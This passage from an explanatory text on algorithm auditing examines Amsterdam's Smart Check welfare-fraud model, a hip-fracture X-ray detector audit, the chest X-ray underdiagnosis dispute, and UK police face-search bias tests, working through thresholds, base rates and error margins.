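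The city's account is more favourable. *Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024) reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. However, the evaluators could not determine from the bias analysis whether the model had a discriminatory effect.

The two accounts may rest on different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article instead describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. If the caseworkers did stop screening, any comparison of their performance with the model's depends on figures from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different. The reporters' version is better supported because they had totals from the pilot data, while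 Openresearch.amsterdam gives no figures.

### Why the result changed

The threshold of 0.56 probably caused the extra investigations. It suited training data in which half the cases deserved investigation, but far fewer may have deserved it in practice.

Suppose a model flags half of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that do not. If 500 of 1,000 applications deserve it, the model flags 400, 250 of them correctly. If only 70 deserve it, the model flags 314, 35 of them correctly. The false discovery rate rises from 37.5% to 89% without any change in the model.

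The same mismatch changes what a score means. When half the training cases deserve investigation, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If the true share is 7%, multiplying those odds by 0.07/0.93 gives corrected odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of deserving investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

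This calculation assumes that live applications differ from the training cases only in their base rate, which is doubtful because caseworkers had picked the training cases. The 7% is also the share that staff flagged, which may differ from the share that deserved it. Lighthouse Reports does not state which data the reconstructed base rates of 47% and 60% describe, but the 29% excess of wrongful flags on non-Dutch applicants matches its figure for the pre-pilot test. If the base rates come from that test, reviewers thought about half of those recent applications were worth investigating, and the mismatch with the training data was much smaller than it would be with a base rate of 7%.

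Still, Lighthouse Reports found that wrongful flags had become more common relative to missed cases in the pilot, as would happen if the threshold were too low. The reporters think raising it would easily have solved this problem. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would have made the flags more reliable only if the model ranked applications well, and the pilot gave little evidence that it did.

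A low threshold is a poor explanation for the reversed bias. It can change the size of a gap between groups, or even reverse it if the groups' scores are distributed differently, but nothing published shows that it did so here. At least three other causes are possible.

The applicants may have changed. The pilot began more than a year after the pre-pilot period ended and covered only a few months. The city could check this without labels by comparing the 15 features and the scores in the two periods.

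Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 146 wrongful flags against 120. That is a gap of 3.3 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.6, so the true gap could be zero. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men instead, the gap would be 6.6 points with a margin of 4.6, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Lighthouse Reports gives relative differences without margins of error, so a reader cannot tell which case applies.

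The pre-pilot figures may be unreliable in the same way. The smallest group that fits all four published percentages for non-Dutch applicants is 345 people, of whom the model wrongly flagged 61, or 17.68%. Larger groups also fit, but if there were only 345 people, the margin of error on that rate would be about 4 percentage points, as large as the gap the city set out to correct.

Finally, a wrongful flag may not have meant the same thing in both tests. Experts judged the pre-pilot cases knowing that their judgements would have no consequences. In the pilot, enforcement staff judged applications as part of their work, knowing that the model had flagged them, and some may have been inclined to agree with it. The city gave staff instructions and training to prevent this. The groups that fared worse in the pilot, women and Dutch nationals, were also the ones caseworkers had wrongly flagged more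 often before. Staff judgements may have influenced both results, or something about these groups' applications may invite unfounded suspicion.

The evidence does not separate the effects of these three causes, but it does rule out that reweighting alone reversed the bias, since the same reweighted model had produced nearly equal results on the earlier applications. Scoring the pilot applications with the original model would show how much the reweighting contributed, though nobody would know the outcome for applications that only the original model flagged. Having several officers independently judge the same sample of applications, without seeing the scores, would measure how much the label depended on the officer.

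### Tests that the city ran for outsiders

European data protection law barred the city from giving reporters the records of individual applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the reporters instead sent code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports believes no government had cooperated with journalists in this way before.

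The totals were counts of right and wrong flags, and of right and wrong decisions not to flag, for the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, before and after reweighting. The city broke them down by gender, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. The reporters discovered the effect on parents from these breakdowns. The city already had the necessary data, but made the comparison only after an outsider asked for it.

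One weakness of this arrangement is that the reporters had to trust the city to run their code as written and not alter the results. They saw no sign of tampering, and the figures largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports. A more concrete problem was that the city could not recreate its original division of the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they supported the same conclusions. The city could have prevented these problems by saving a fixed copy of each data set when it first tested the model.

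Totals also limit follow-up questions. Hans de Zwart, a researcher and digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model corrected for migrants overall could still treat women with a migration background unfairly. Separate totals for women and for non-Dutch applicants cannot show whether this happened, so the reporters would have needed the city to run another test on smaller groups, with wider margins of error. Without the individual applications, outsiders also cannot check whether caseworkers labelled them correctly, which is the most serious limitation for an auditor who doubts the labels.

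### The decision to stop

De Zwart advised the city in early November 2023 to abandon Smart Check. He argued that it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown a need great enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the system, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It had projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year.

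Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. A longer pilot would have narrowed the margins of error, and the city could have raised the threshold in the meantime. But it would also have meant investigating more real applicants with a model that had so far shown no clear advantage.

The caseworkers could not meet a standard of certainty either. When the city stopped the pilot, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this a decision in itself. His point is good, but it supports repairing the caseworkers' process at least as much as keeping the model.

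Other critics would have objected even if the model had tested better. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, called for an end to the project. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city responded by removing some variables, such as age, but went ahead. Amnesty International wants governments banned from using risk-profiling algorithms (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

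The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. In the City of Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced another pilot to see whether bias plays a role. It would add random checks to those prompted by specific signals. Like the random tax examinations, the random checks would cover people nobody had suspected.

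## An X-ray fracture detector, examined failure by failure

Amsterdam overlooked Smart Check's bias against parents because the city had not tested for it. Medical auditors can miss even more, because a scan can be unusual in ways that no patient record mentions. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) proposed a procedure for listing possible failures in advance and then searching for the ones nobody listed. Their worked example is a hip-fracture detector built on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited the detector before any clinical use, in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*.

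The detector's labels were unusually reliable. The researchers combined X-ray reports with later scans and surgical records over at least six months, and surgeons had operated on 91% of the fractures in the main test data. The data's weakness was poor coverage of some kinds of hip, which are rare in any hospital's files.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find the weak points of a process before anything goes wrong. They break the process into steps and list the ways each step could fail, along with the consequences. They rate each failure by how severe it is, how often it is likely to happen and how hard it would be to detect before it did harm. They then combine the ratings, usually by multiplying them, into a "risk priority number", which they use to decide what to deal with first.

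Liu and colleagues built this analysis into an audit with five stages, adapted from a general framework for AI by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors write down the intended use and the intended effect on care. In Adelaide, a positive result would lead to admission by the orthopaedic team, and the aims included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans.
2. **Mapping.** They list what could go wrong in the software and in the clinical work around it, and rank the risks.
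3. **Collecting.** They gather the model, descriptions of its data and the results of earlier tests.
4. **Testing.** They look for the listed failures and for unlisted ones.
5. **Reflection.** They assign actions to developers and clinical staff, and plan the next audit.

The hip audit rated severity from 1 (no injury and no intervention needed) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The auditors left out ease of detection because staff would have struggled to notice most of the failures, so the detection scores would have been nearly identical.

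Multiplying the two ratings gives the same score of 4 to a possibly fatal error that happens once in six months and a harmless one that happens several times a day. Liu and colleagues therefore use the score only to rank risks, and warn against treating any value as safe. They also concede that FMEA can be incomplete and hard to reproduce. It is useful mainly because it makes auditors think about the consequences of errors, which an accuracy figure doesn't measure.

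### Better than radiologists on average

The researchers trained the detector on 45,786 images of single hips, 4,861 of them fractured. They then compared it with five radiologists on 400 other hips, half of them fractured. The detector's AUC was 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists. It missed 4.5% of the fractures and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the unfractured hips. The lowest miss rate for any doctor tested was 5.5%, and the lowest false-alarm rate was 2.5%.

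The comparison somewhat favoured the software. Radiologists could answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging", which the researchers counted as a missed fracture because one aim was to avoid further scans. When they counted those answers as positive findings instead, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, and the detector's score fell within the margin of error.

The detector also ranked hips well at Stanford University Medical Center in California, where its AUC was 0.980 on 81 images. But it missed 10 of the 40 fractures there, compared with 9 of 200 in Adelaide. With so few fractures, the true share missed at Stanford could be anywhere from about 13% to 41%, though even 13% is well above Adelaide's 4.5%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged the detector clinically unusable at Stanford with its existing threshold.

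This can happen because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score falls but the order stays the same, the AUC does not change, yet fewer fractures score above a fixed threshold. The team had chosen its threshold, 0.62, on Adelaide data to match the best radiologist's detection rate. At Stanford, a threshold of 0.0001 caught about 97% of fractures and wrongly flagged 5 of the 41 other hips. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the new threshold on the same images they tested it on. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, wrote that the team had no reasonable explanation for the shift.

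### The ten errors behind the average

On the 400 Adelaide hips, the detector missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. Comparisons by age and sex showed nothing unusual. A radiologist sorted the fractures by location and by how far the bone had shifted. The detector did worse than the radiologists only on the subtlest fractures, of which there were just nine, with an AUC of 0.964 against 0.982.

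The radiologist then examined each of the ten errors and noticed that abnormal bones appeared unusually often among them. She went back through the 400 images and found six such hips, with either Paget's disease, which disrupts the bone's internal structure, or a severely deformed femoral head. The detector had misread three of the six, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall. With only six cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. She had also chosen this group because of its errors, which tends to exaggerate the rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues rightly present such findings as leads for further testing.

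The detector also missed a fracture in which the bone had shifted a long way, which a doctor would normally see easily. This error did not show up in the subgroup results, where the AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. The AUC can be perfect even when the detector misses a fracture, because the fracture can score higher than every healthy hip and still fall below the threshold.

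Heat maps of the image areas that most influenced the detector suggested that it relied on Shenton's line, a smooth curve that doctors also check. In the missed case, the broken pieces of bone formed a similar curve, which might explain the mistake. However, heat maps are unreliable, and a single case is weak evidence.

The table sets out the main problems and the action each called for.

| Problem | Evidence | Action |
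|---|---|---|
| Threshold fails at another hospital | 10 of 40 fractures missed | Choose a local threshold before use |
| Abnormal bones | 3 errors in 6 cases | Monitor, and exclude deformed hips if more cases confirm the problem |
| Obvious fracture missed | 1 case | Plan with clinical teams how the detector's results will affect care |
| Metal implants | Left out of training and testing | Software identifies these hips and excludes them |
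| Race and ethnicity | No data | Obtain the data before claiming equal performance |

A clinician who also looks at the X-ray would probably catch the obvious fracture, but one who trusts a negative result might send the patient home. The researchers excluded 18,981 of 69,344 hip images because they showed implants, so the published accuracy does not apply to 27% of the hip images in the hospital's files.

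When developers know which cases fail, Liu and colleagues suggest retraining with more examples of those cases, giving existing examples more weight, or simulating new ones. A hospital that cannot change the software can add human checks, restrict its use or withdraw it. It can also set in advance the performance level below which it will stop using the software. Restricting use harms the excluded patients if they then receive worse care.

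The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommended that imaging departments appoint a radiologist with the skills to audit algorithms. It was also adding audits to its practice standards, according to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022).

### Finding failures that nobody listed

Reading errors one by one, as the radiologist did in Adelaide, works best when the auditor can compare them with similar cases that the software got right. But this method can't reveal errors on a type of patient who is absent from the test set. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, a random test set of 400 has about a two-in-three chance of including nobody with it.

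Subgroup tests can reveal a failure even when no single error looks strange. In earlier work that Liu and colleagues describe, a model for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain and 0.77 on those without one. A drain is a treatment for the condition, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. Somebody had to label the drains to make this comparison possible. A group with no members in the test set has no row in the results, and readers may not notice that it is missing.

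A clustering program can also do some of the sorting. It describes each image by a set of numbers and groups images whose numbers are similar. The auditor checks whether errors are concentrated in one cluster, then looks for what the images in that cluster have in common. Related methods can reveal a risk before any errors occur. When Liu and colleagues plotted brain scans by their main differences, the scans separated by hospital, so a model trained on them might learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. However, clustering cannot reveal patients who are missing from the data, and it may group a handful of unusual patients into a larger cluster, where the auditor may overlook them.

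Auditors can also change something in the input that should not matter and see whether the result changes. DeGrave and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues cite, used this method to show that the left and right markers on an X-ray and the position of the patient's shoulders could cause errors in a COVID-19 detector. Of the four tools, only this one can examine kinds of cases missing from the test set, because an auditor can simulate them. But the auditor has to think of those cases first, and a simulated image may lack whatever causes the model to fail on real ones.

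Comparing the test set with the patients the hospital treats is a more direct check for missing groups. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers provide a datasheet describing who is in the data and how they were selected. Developers can share this even if the images are confidential. If the comparison reveals a gap, the organisation needs new test cases and may have to build a test set for the purpose, as with UK police face search.

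### The dispute over chest X-ray models

Even a test set that includes every group can mislead if its labels are wrong. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three US collections with 707,626 images in total. They measured underdiagnosis as the share of ill patients for whom a model reported "no finding", meaning no disease. (The paper calls this a false positive rate, because the model is predicting the label "no finding".)

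In the collection from a Boston hospital, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. The rate was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In the collection from the National Institutes of Health, whose research hospital selects its patients, men and people over 80 had the highest rates instead, though the figures for the oldest patients were based on few images.

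Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, meaning the models wrongly reported disease in fewer of their healthy members. Random errors would have raised both rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively labelling underserved patients as healthy and might be amplifying a bias among doctors.

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that differences between the groups' data could produce such a pattern. In the Stanford collection, 9% of images of Black women over 40 were labeled "no finding", compared with 21% for Black women under 40. Suppose an ambiguous image is five times as common among healthy people as among ill ones, and the model can estimate a patient's age from the X-ray. For an older woman with such an image, the odds of being healthy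 are 0.09/0.91 × 5, a probability of 33%. For a younger woman, the probability is 57%. If the model assigns "no finding" when this probability exceeds 50%, only the younger woman gets that label, so the model will miss more illness among young women and overdiagnose fewer of them.

The labels might also be wrong. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that they could contain doctors' biases. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that the test images were a random part of the same collections, so testing could make a biased model look fair or a fair model look biased.

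If doctors overlooked disease in Black patients, the resulting label errors would not explain the reported underdiagnosis. Suppose doctors missed disease in 100 Black patients and their reports became "no finding" labels. A model that correctly detected the disease would appear to have overdiagnosed 100 healthy people. A fair model would appear to underdiagnose a group only if the labels recorded disease in healthy members of that group. The labelling software may have made that error, since nobody had checked its accuracy by group.

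Different base rates therefore look like a stronger objection than biased test labels, at least for age. They would also explain why, in the original study, a "no finding" was more often correct for younger patients than for older ones. But a model that had learned to copy doctors' missed diagnoses would also lean towards "no finding", so the original explanation remains possible. Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, raised the related problem that groups may differ in several ways at once. The original team replied to both critiques.

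Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that unequal underdiagnosis is harmful even if it results from different base rates. They are right that a missed diagnosis harms an ill patient whatever the cause. The organisation still needs to know the cause, because separate thresholds or reweighting can correct for different base rates but cannot restore diagnoses that doctors never made.

### What would settle it

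A test set with labels that do not come from the original reports would provide the deciding evidence. Several radiologists could reread a random sample of images from each group without knowing the patients' race or the first diagnosis, and check their readings against later scans where these exist. The sample would have to include images labelled "no finding", because these would include any disease the original reports missed. Researchers could then retrain the model on data in which every group has the same age mix and share of healthy people.

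| Result | Likely cause of the gap | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gap disappears with the new labels | Errors in the test labels | Correct the test labels before changing the model |
| Gap remains, but disappears after retraining on balanced data | Different ages or base rates | Reweight the data or adjust thresholds |
| Gap remains after both, and the old labels missed more disease in the affected groups | Model learned from missed diagnoses | Relabel the training data |

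More than one cause could be at work, in which case each step would remove only part of the gap.

Newer models show similar gaps. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) examined a model that learns from both images and text, and found more underdiagnosis in groups such as Black women. In the journal version, published in 2025, underdiagnosis rates on the Boston collection differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis again moved in opposite directions. This evaluation used the same "no finding" measure, so the same objections apply, and a more advanced model does not resolve them.

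### Looking for label errors without true labels

Rereading thousands of scans is expensive, so auditors would benefit from a way to find suspect labels first. The May 2026 framework by Parikh and colleagues, which looks for confident disagreement between a model and its training labels, does this for segmentation, the task of outlining an object in an image. It has four steps:

1. Divide the images into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no model judges an image it has learned from.
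2. For pixels labelled as object, calculate the average probability that the models give to "object", and do the same for background. These averages are the thresholds for a confident prediction.
3. Mark every pixel where a confident prediction contradicts the label.
4. In each image, divide the number of marked pixels by the area covered by either the recorded or the predicted outline, then average the results for each group.

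Suppose an annotator's outline covers 1,000 pixels, and the model's covers the same 1,000 plus 100 more. If the model is confident about 80 of the extra pixels, the suspected error rate is 80/1,100, or 7.3%. The method also records the direction of the disagreement, which here suggests the annotator drew the outline too small.

Parikh and colleagues tested the method on 30,000 photographs of faces, shrinking some of the women's outlines and leaving the men's alone. The suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1% with no outlines shrunk to 9.3% with a quarter shrunk and 15.0% with half shrunk, while the men's rate stayed around 3%. The usual accuracy comparison was misleading on the same photographs. When the researchers increased the share of shrunken outlines from half to three quarters, the gap measured against the recorded labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, although the true gap grew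 from 5.5 to 17.0.

The method works less well when nearly a whole group is mislabelled. After the researchers shrank every woman's outline, the signal weakened because the models had learned the small outlines as correct, so their predictions differed less from the labels. The method can also miss small errors. In a set of cell images where the alternative outlines changed only about 4% of pixels, the suspected error rate for the affected group barely changed, from 10.1% to 9.9%.

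The method's results are also hard to interpret when groups already differ. On a set of skin-lesion images, the suspected error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers altered any labels. Annotators may have outlined lesions on darker skin less accurately, or those lesions may be harder to outline, and the method cannot distinguish between these explanations.

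Parikh and colleagues also tested a repair. Their model learns how the outlines differ between groups, then draws every outline in the style of the group with the better labels. This cut the true accuracy gap from 5.5 points to 0.5 when half the women's outlines were shrunk, and from 21.0 to 8.9 when all of them were. Standard fairness corrections had barely changed the gap in the half-shrunk test. The repair reproduces the bias unless at least one group has sound labels. An automatic version picks the group whose labels the model fits most easily, but those labels may be easier to fit only because the group's images are simpler, so the researchers recommend that experts check the choice.

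A similar check on chest X-ray labels could help radiologists decide which images to reread first. But if doctors had missed a disease in almost everyone from one group who had it, the models would have learned to miss it too, and the check would flag few of those images.

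## UK police face search, tested on a purpose-built image set

Police records cannot show how often face-search software suggests the wrong person, because officers often never learn who was in the picture. The UK's National Physical Laboratory instead tested the software on photographs of 401 people whose identities it knew. The software, made by Cognitec and used by police forces across the UK, suggested wrong matches far more often for Black and Asian people than for white people. Police chiefs raised the match threshold in response, then lowered it a month later.

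### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, taken when police detain someone. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that these include photographs of large numbers of people who were never charged with a crime. When officers want to identify someone in footage from a security camera, phone or doorbell, they submit a still image, called the probe. The software scores how closely the probe resembles each photograph in the database and returns the closest matches.

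A trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month and treat the results as intelligence, not proof, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

Two settings control the list, the maximum number of candidates and the match threshold. The threshold is the score a photograph must exceed to appear. Without a threshold, the software always returns the closest faces it can find, even if the person in the probe has never been in custody. A higher threshold removes more of these wrong candidates, but it can also remove the right person if the probe is poor.

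Police can change both settings, but they cannot retrain the algorithm, which the Home Office bought as a finished product. Testing it requires much less access than retraining it, because anyone who can run searches and already knows the right answers can count the errors.

### A test with known answers

The test set came from London's Metropolitan Police, which had it made in 2022 to evaluate another company's software. The 401 people in it were actors and extras from agencies, plus volunteers under 18 from the Police Cadets, and all had consented to the use of their images. Each posed for custody-style photographs, phone and camera pictures, and selfies. To give the software many other faces to search through, the police added about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

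The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes two kinds of search. In 3,513 searches, the database included a custody-style photograph of the person in the probe image. The true match rate is the share of these searches that returned the right person. In another 3,914, the laboratory left that photograph out, so any candidate the software returned was wrong. The false match rate is the share of these searches that returned anyone. It corresponds to the false positive rate in earlier cases, but it counts searches instead of people.

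With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But that figure does not cover searches for people who are not in the database, all of which would return wrong candidates without a threshold. The laboratory therefore repeated the analysis at several thresholds. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rates were as follows.

| | People in the test | False match rate | Standard error |
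|---|---|---|---|
| White | 168 | 0.04% | 0.04 points |
| Asian | 98 | 4.0% | 1.1 points |
| Black | 111 | 5.5% | 1.5 points |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 0.1 points |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 0.9 points |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 2.2 points |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 2.6 points |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0.3 points |

Among Black people, the rate differed greatly between women and men. An audit that compared only ethnic groups would have missed this difference, and so would one that compared only women (3.8%) with men (1.5%) across all ethnic groups. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

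### What 401 people can establish

The standard error measures how much a rate would typically vary if the laboratory repeated the test with different people. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so the true rate for Black women is probably between about 5% and 15%.

That range is wide because the test had thousands of searches but only 60 Black women. With about ten photographs each, they supplied 586 searches. If every search were independent, the standard error would be √(0.099 × 0.901 / 586), or 1.2 percentage points. The published standard error is more than twice that, presumably because a woman who resembles someone in the database will resemble them in several of her photographs. To narrow the range, the laboratory would need to test more people rather than add pictures of the same people.

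The white rate is even less certain in relative terms. White people accounted for about 1,600 searches, and 0.04% of 1,600 is less than one, so the rate appears to be based on a single false match. This uncertainty affects the most widely quoted finding, reported by the journalists Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings. Two more false matches among white women would have reduced that ratio to about 33. There is no doubt that a large gap exists, because the probability of seeing such a difference between white people and the other two groups by chance was below one in 1,000.

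The evidence for other differences is weaker. The laboratory made six main comparisons of false match rates without adjusting for the number of tests, although it acknowledged that running many tests makes a chance finding more likely. Dividing the usual 0.05 limit by six gives a stricter limit of about 0.008. The difference between Black women and Black men would meet it, but the overall difference between women and men, with a p-value of 0.025, would not.

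The groups are also broad. "Black" combines people of African and Caribbean descent, and the 24 people in the mixed and other category have no results of their own. Error rates can differ greatly between narrower groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites research in which the most accurate system as of March 2025 produced false matches 358 times as often for women over 65 from West Africa as for men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50. A test set of 401 people has too few members of such groups to detect a difference between them unless it is enormous.

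### The threshold as a repair

Raising the threshold reduced false matches for every group in the test, and no one had to change the algorithm.

| Threshold | True match rate | False match rate | False match rate, Black women | False match rate, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
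| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 seems worthwhile. In every 1,000 searches for people in the database, the software would miss 16 more of them. In every 1,000 searches for people not in the database, 25 fewer would produce a wrong candidate, or 87 fewer if the probe images all showed Black women.

Whether raising the threshold reduces bias depends on how an auditor measures it. Between 0.70 and 0.80, the gap in false matches between Black and white women shrinks from 57 percentage points to 10, but the ratio grows from about 5 to about 100. An auditor who reported only the ratio would conclude that the stricter setting was less fair, although it produces far fewer false matches of Black women. The percentage-point gap is the better measure here because it reflects how many people are affected.

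A very strict threshold creates a different disparity. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 97.9% of the Asian people in the database, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people. The laboratory regards a missed match as having little effect on the person in the probe image, whom police fail to identify, but it may matter to the victim of the crime.

Police could in theory set a separate threshold for each group, as Chouldechova suggested for risk scores. With thresholds of 0.85 for Black women and 0.75 for white men, the false match rates in the test would have been similar, at 1.2% and 1.6%. But officers would have to judge an unknown person's race and sex from a picture that may be blurred, then knowingly apply different rules to different groups.

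The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use. The Home Office disclosed that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. The laboratory's table shows a rate that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. If police use 0.75, the relevant false match rate for Black women is the 38.5% measured in the test, much worse than the published headline figure. The Home Office said the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

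### Raised, then reversed within about a month

In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Jones (2026) said the Home Office had early findings from the laboratory in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September, and their council ordered forces to use a higher threshold. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. According to council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the share of searches returning possible matches fell from 56% to 14% after the threshold was raised.

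According to the same documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias, but forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". This objection was serious because a search that returns nobody gives an investigator nothing to follow up, and some of these investigations concern violent or sexual crimes.

The fall from 56% to 14% in searches returning possible matches does not show how many correct matches the police lost, because all the matches a search returns may be wrong. If the software had performed as it did in the laboratory, nearly all the lost matches would have been wrong. There, it found at least 91.9% of the people in the database at any threshold up to 0.90. At that rate, if only 14% of searches returned anyone, at most about 15% were for people in the database. At least about 41 of the original 56 percentage points would then have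 been searches that returned only false matches.

However, performance in the field may have been much worse. The table shows two invented scenarios that both produce the published totals. The first follows the laboratory's results. The second assumes that half the searches are for people in the database, but that poor images cut the true match rate from 90% to 25% when the threshold rises.

| Per 1,000 searches | Right person returned, before | Right person returned, after | Only wrong people returned, before | Only wrong people returned, after |
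|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images as good as in the test | 152 | 140 | 408 | 0 |
| Poor images | 450 | 125 | 110 | 15 |

In the first scenario the police lose 12 correct leads and avoid 408 wrong ones, which would make the reversal hard to defend. In the second they lose 325 correct leads and avoid 95 wrong ones, which would make it much easier to defend. Police could have found out which scenario was closer to the truth by taking a random sample of searches that no longer returned anyone and using other evidence from those investigations to check how often the old list had included the right person. Without such a check, both the forces' complaint and the claim that a better setting was available rest on an assumption about image quality.

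### Why the test and the field differ

The test photographs were much better than most crime footage. Faces were in focus and unobstructed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A doorbell camera may capture a small, blurred face from above, which lowers the similarity score for the right person. A threshold that removed few true matches in the laboratory may then remove many. The National Physical Laboratory warned that police might need to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their images. Similarly, Amsterdam's threshold failed because the city had chosen it using data with a different base rate.

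The custody photographs can be poor too. HMICS, Scotland's police inspectorate, deliberately avoided the term "facial recognition" in its *Audit and assurance review of the use of the facial search functionality* because images in the Scottish and UK databases lacked sufficient resolution. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a later Scottish review found a "sizeable portion" of images collected between 2019 and 2024 unusable for this purpose.

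At the same threshold, false matches should also be more common in the field than in the test, because a search of 19 million photographs has about 100 times as many chances to match a face to a stranger as a search of 180,000.

False matches may also be distributed differently across groups in operation. The laboratory searched equal numbers of photographs from each group, which helps isolate the algorithm's behaviour, but the national database is unlikely to be balanced. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, 69% of the people in the six groups were white men and 1% were Black women. If the database had the same mix, it would contain about 440 times as many white men as the test set but only six times as many Black women. Since false candidates usually belong to the same group as the person in the probe photograph, false matches would rise much more for white men. The relative gap between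 groups could therefore be far smaller in operation than in the laboratory, even though every group's false match rate would be higher.

The purpose-built test set reliably showed that the algorithm treats groups differently under equal conditions, which no analysis of police records could have done. That result is too narrow for choosing an operational threshold, which requires a second test with degraded images and a much larger database. The laboratory could have made degraded images by blurring and shrinking the photographs it already had, though artificial blur may not reproduce every fault of a real camera.

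### Whose photographs police search

A false match harms a stranger in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the probe image. How often this happens to people in each group depends on the algorithm and on whose photographs police submit.

The laboratory separated these two influences by weighting its probes in two ways. It looked at searches for people who were not in the database, with a threshold of 0.70, and recorded who appeared as the top candidate. It first weighted the six groups of probes equally, then in proportion to arrests.

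| | Share of top candidates, groups searched equally | Share of probes, in proportion to arrests | Share of top candidates, in proportion to arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 7.2% | 27% |
| Black women | 37% | 1.0% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 8.6% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 13.3% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69.2% | 29% |

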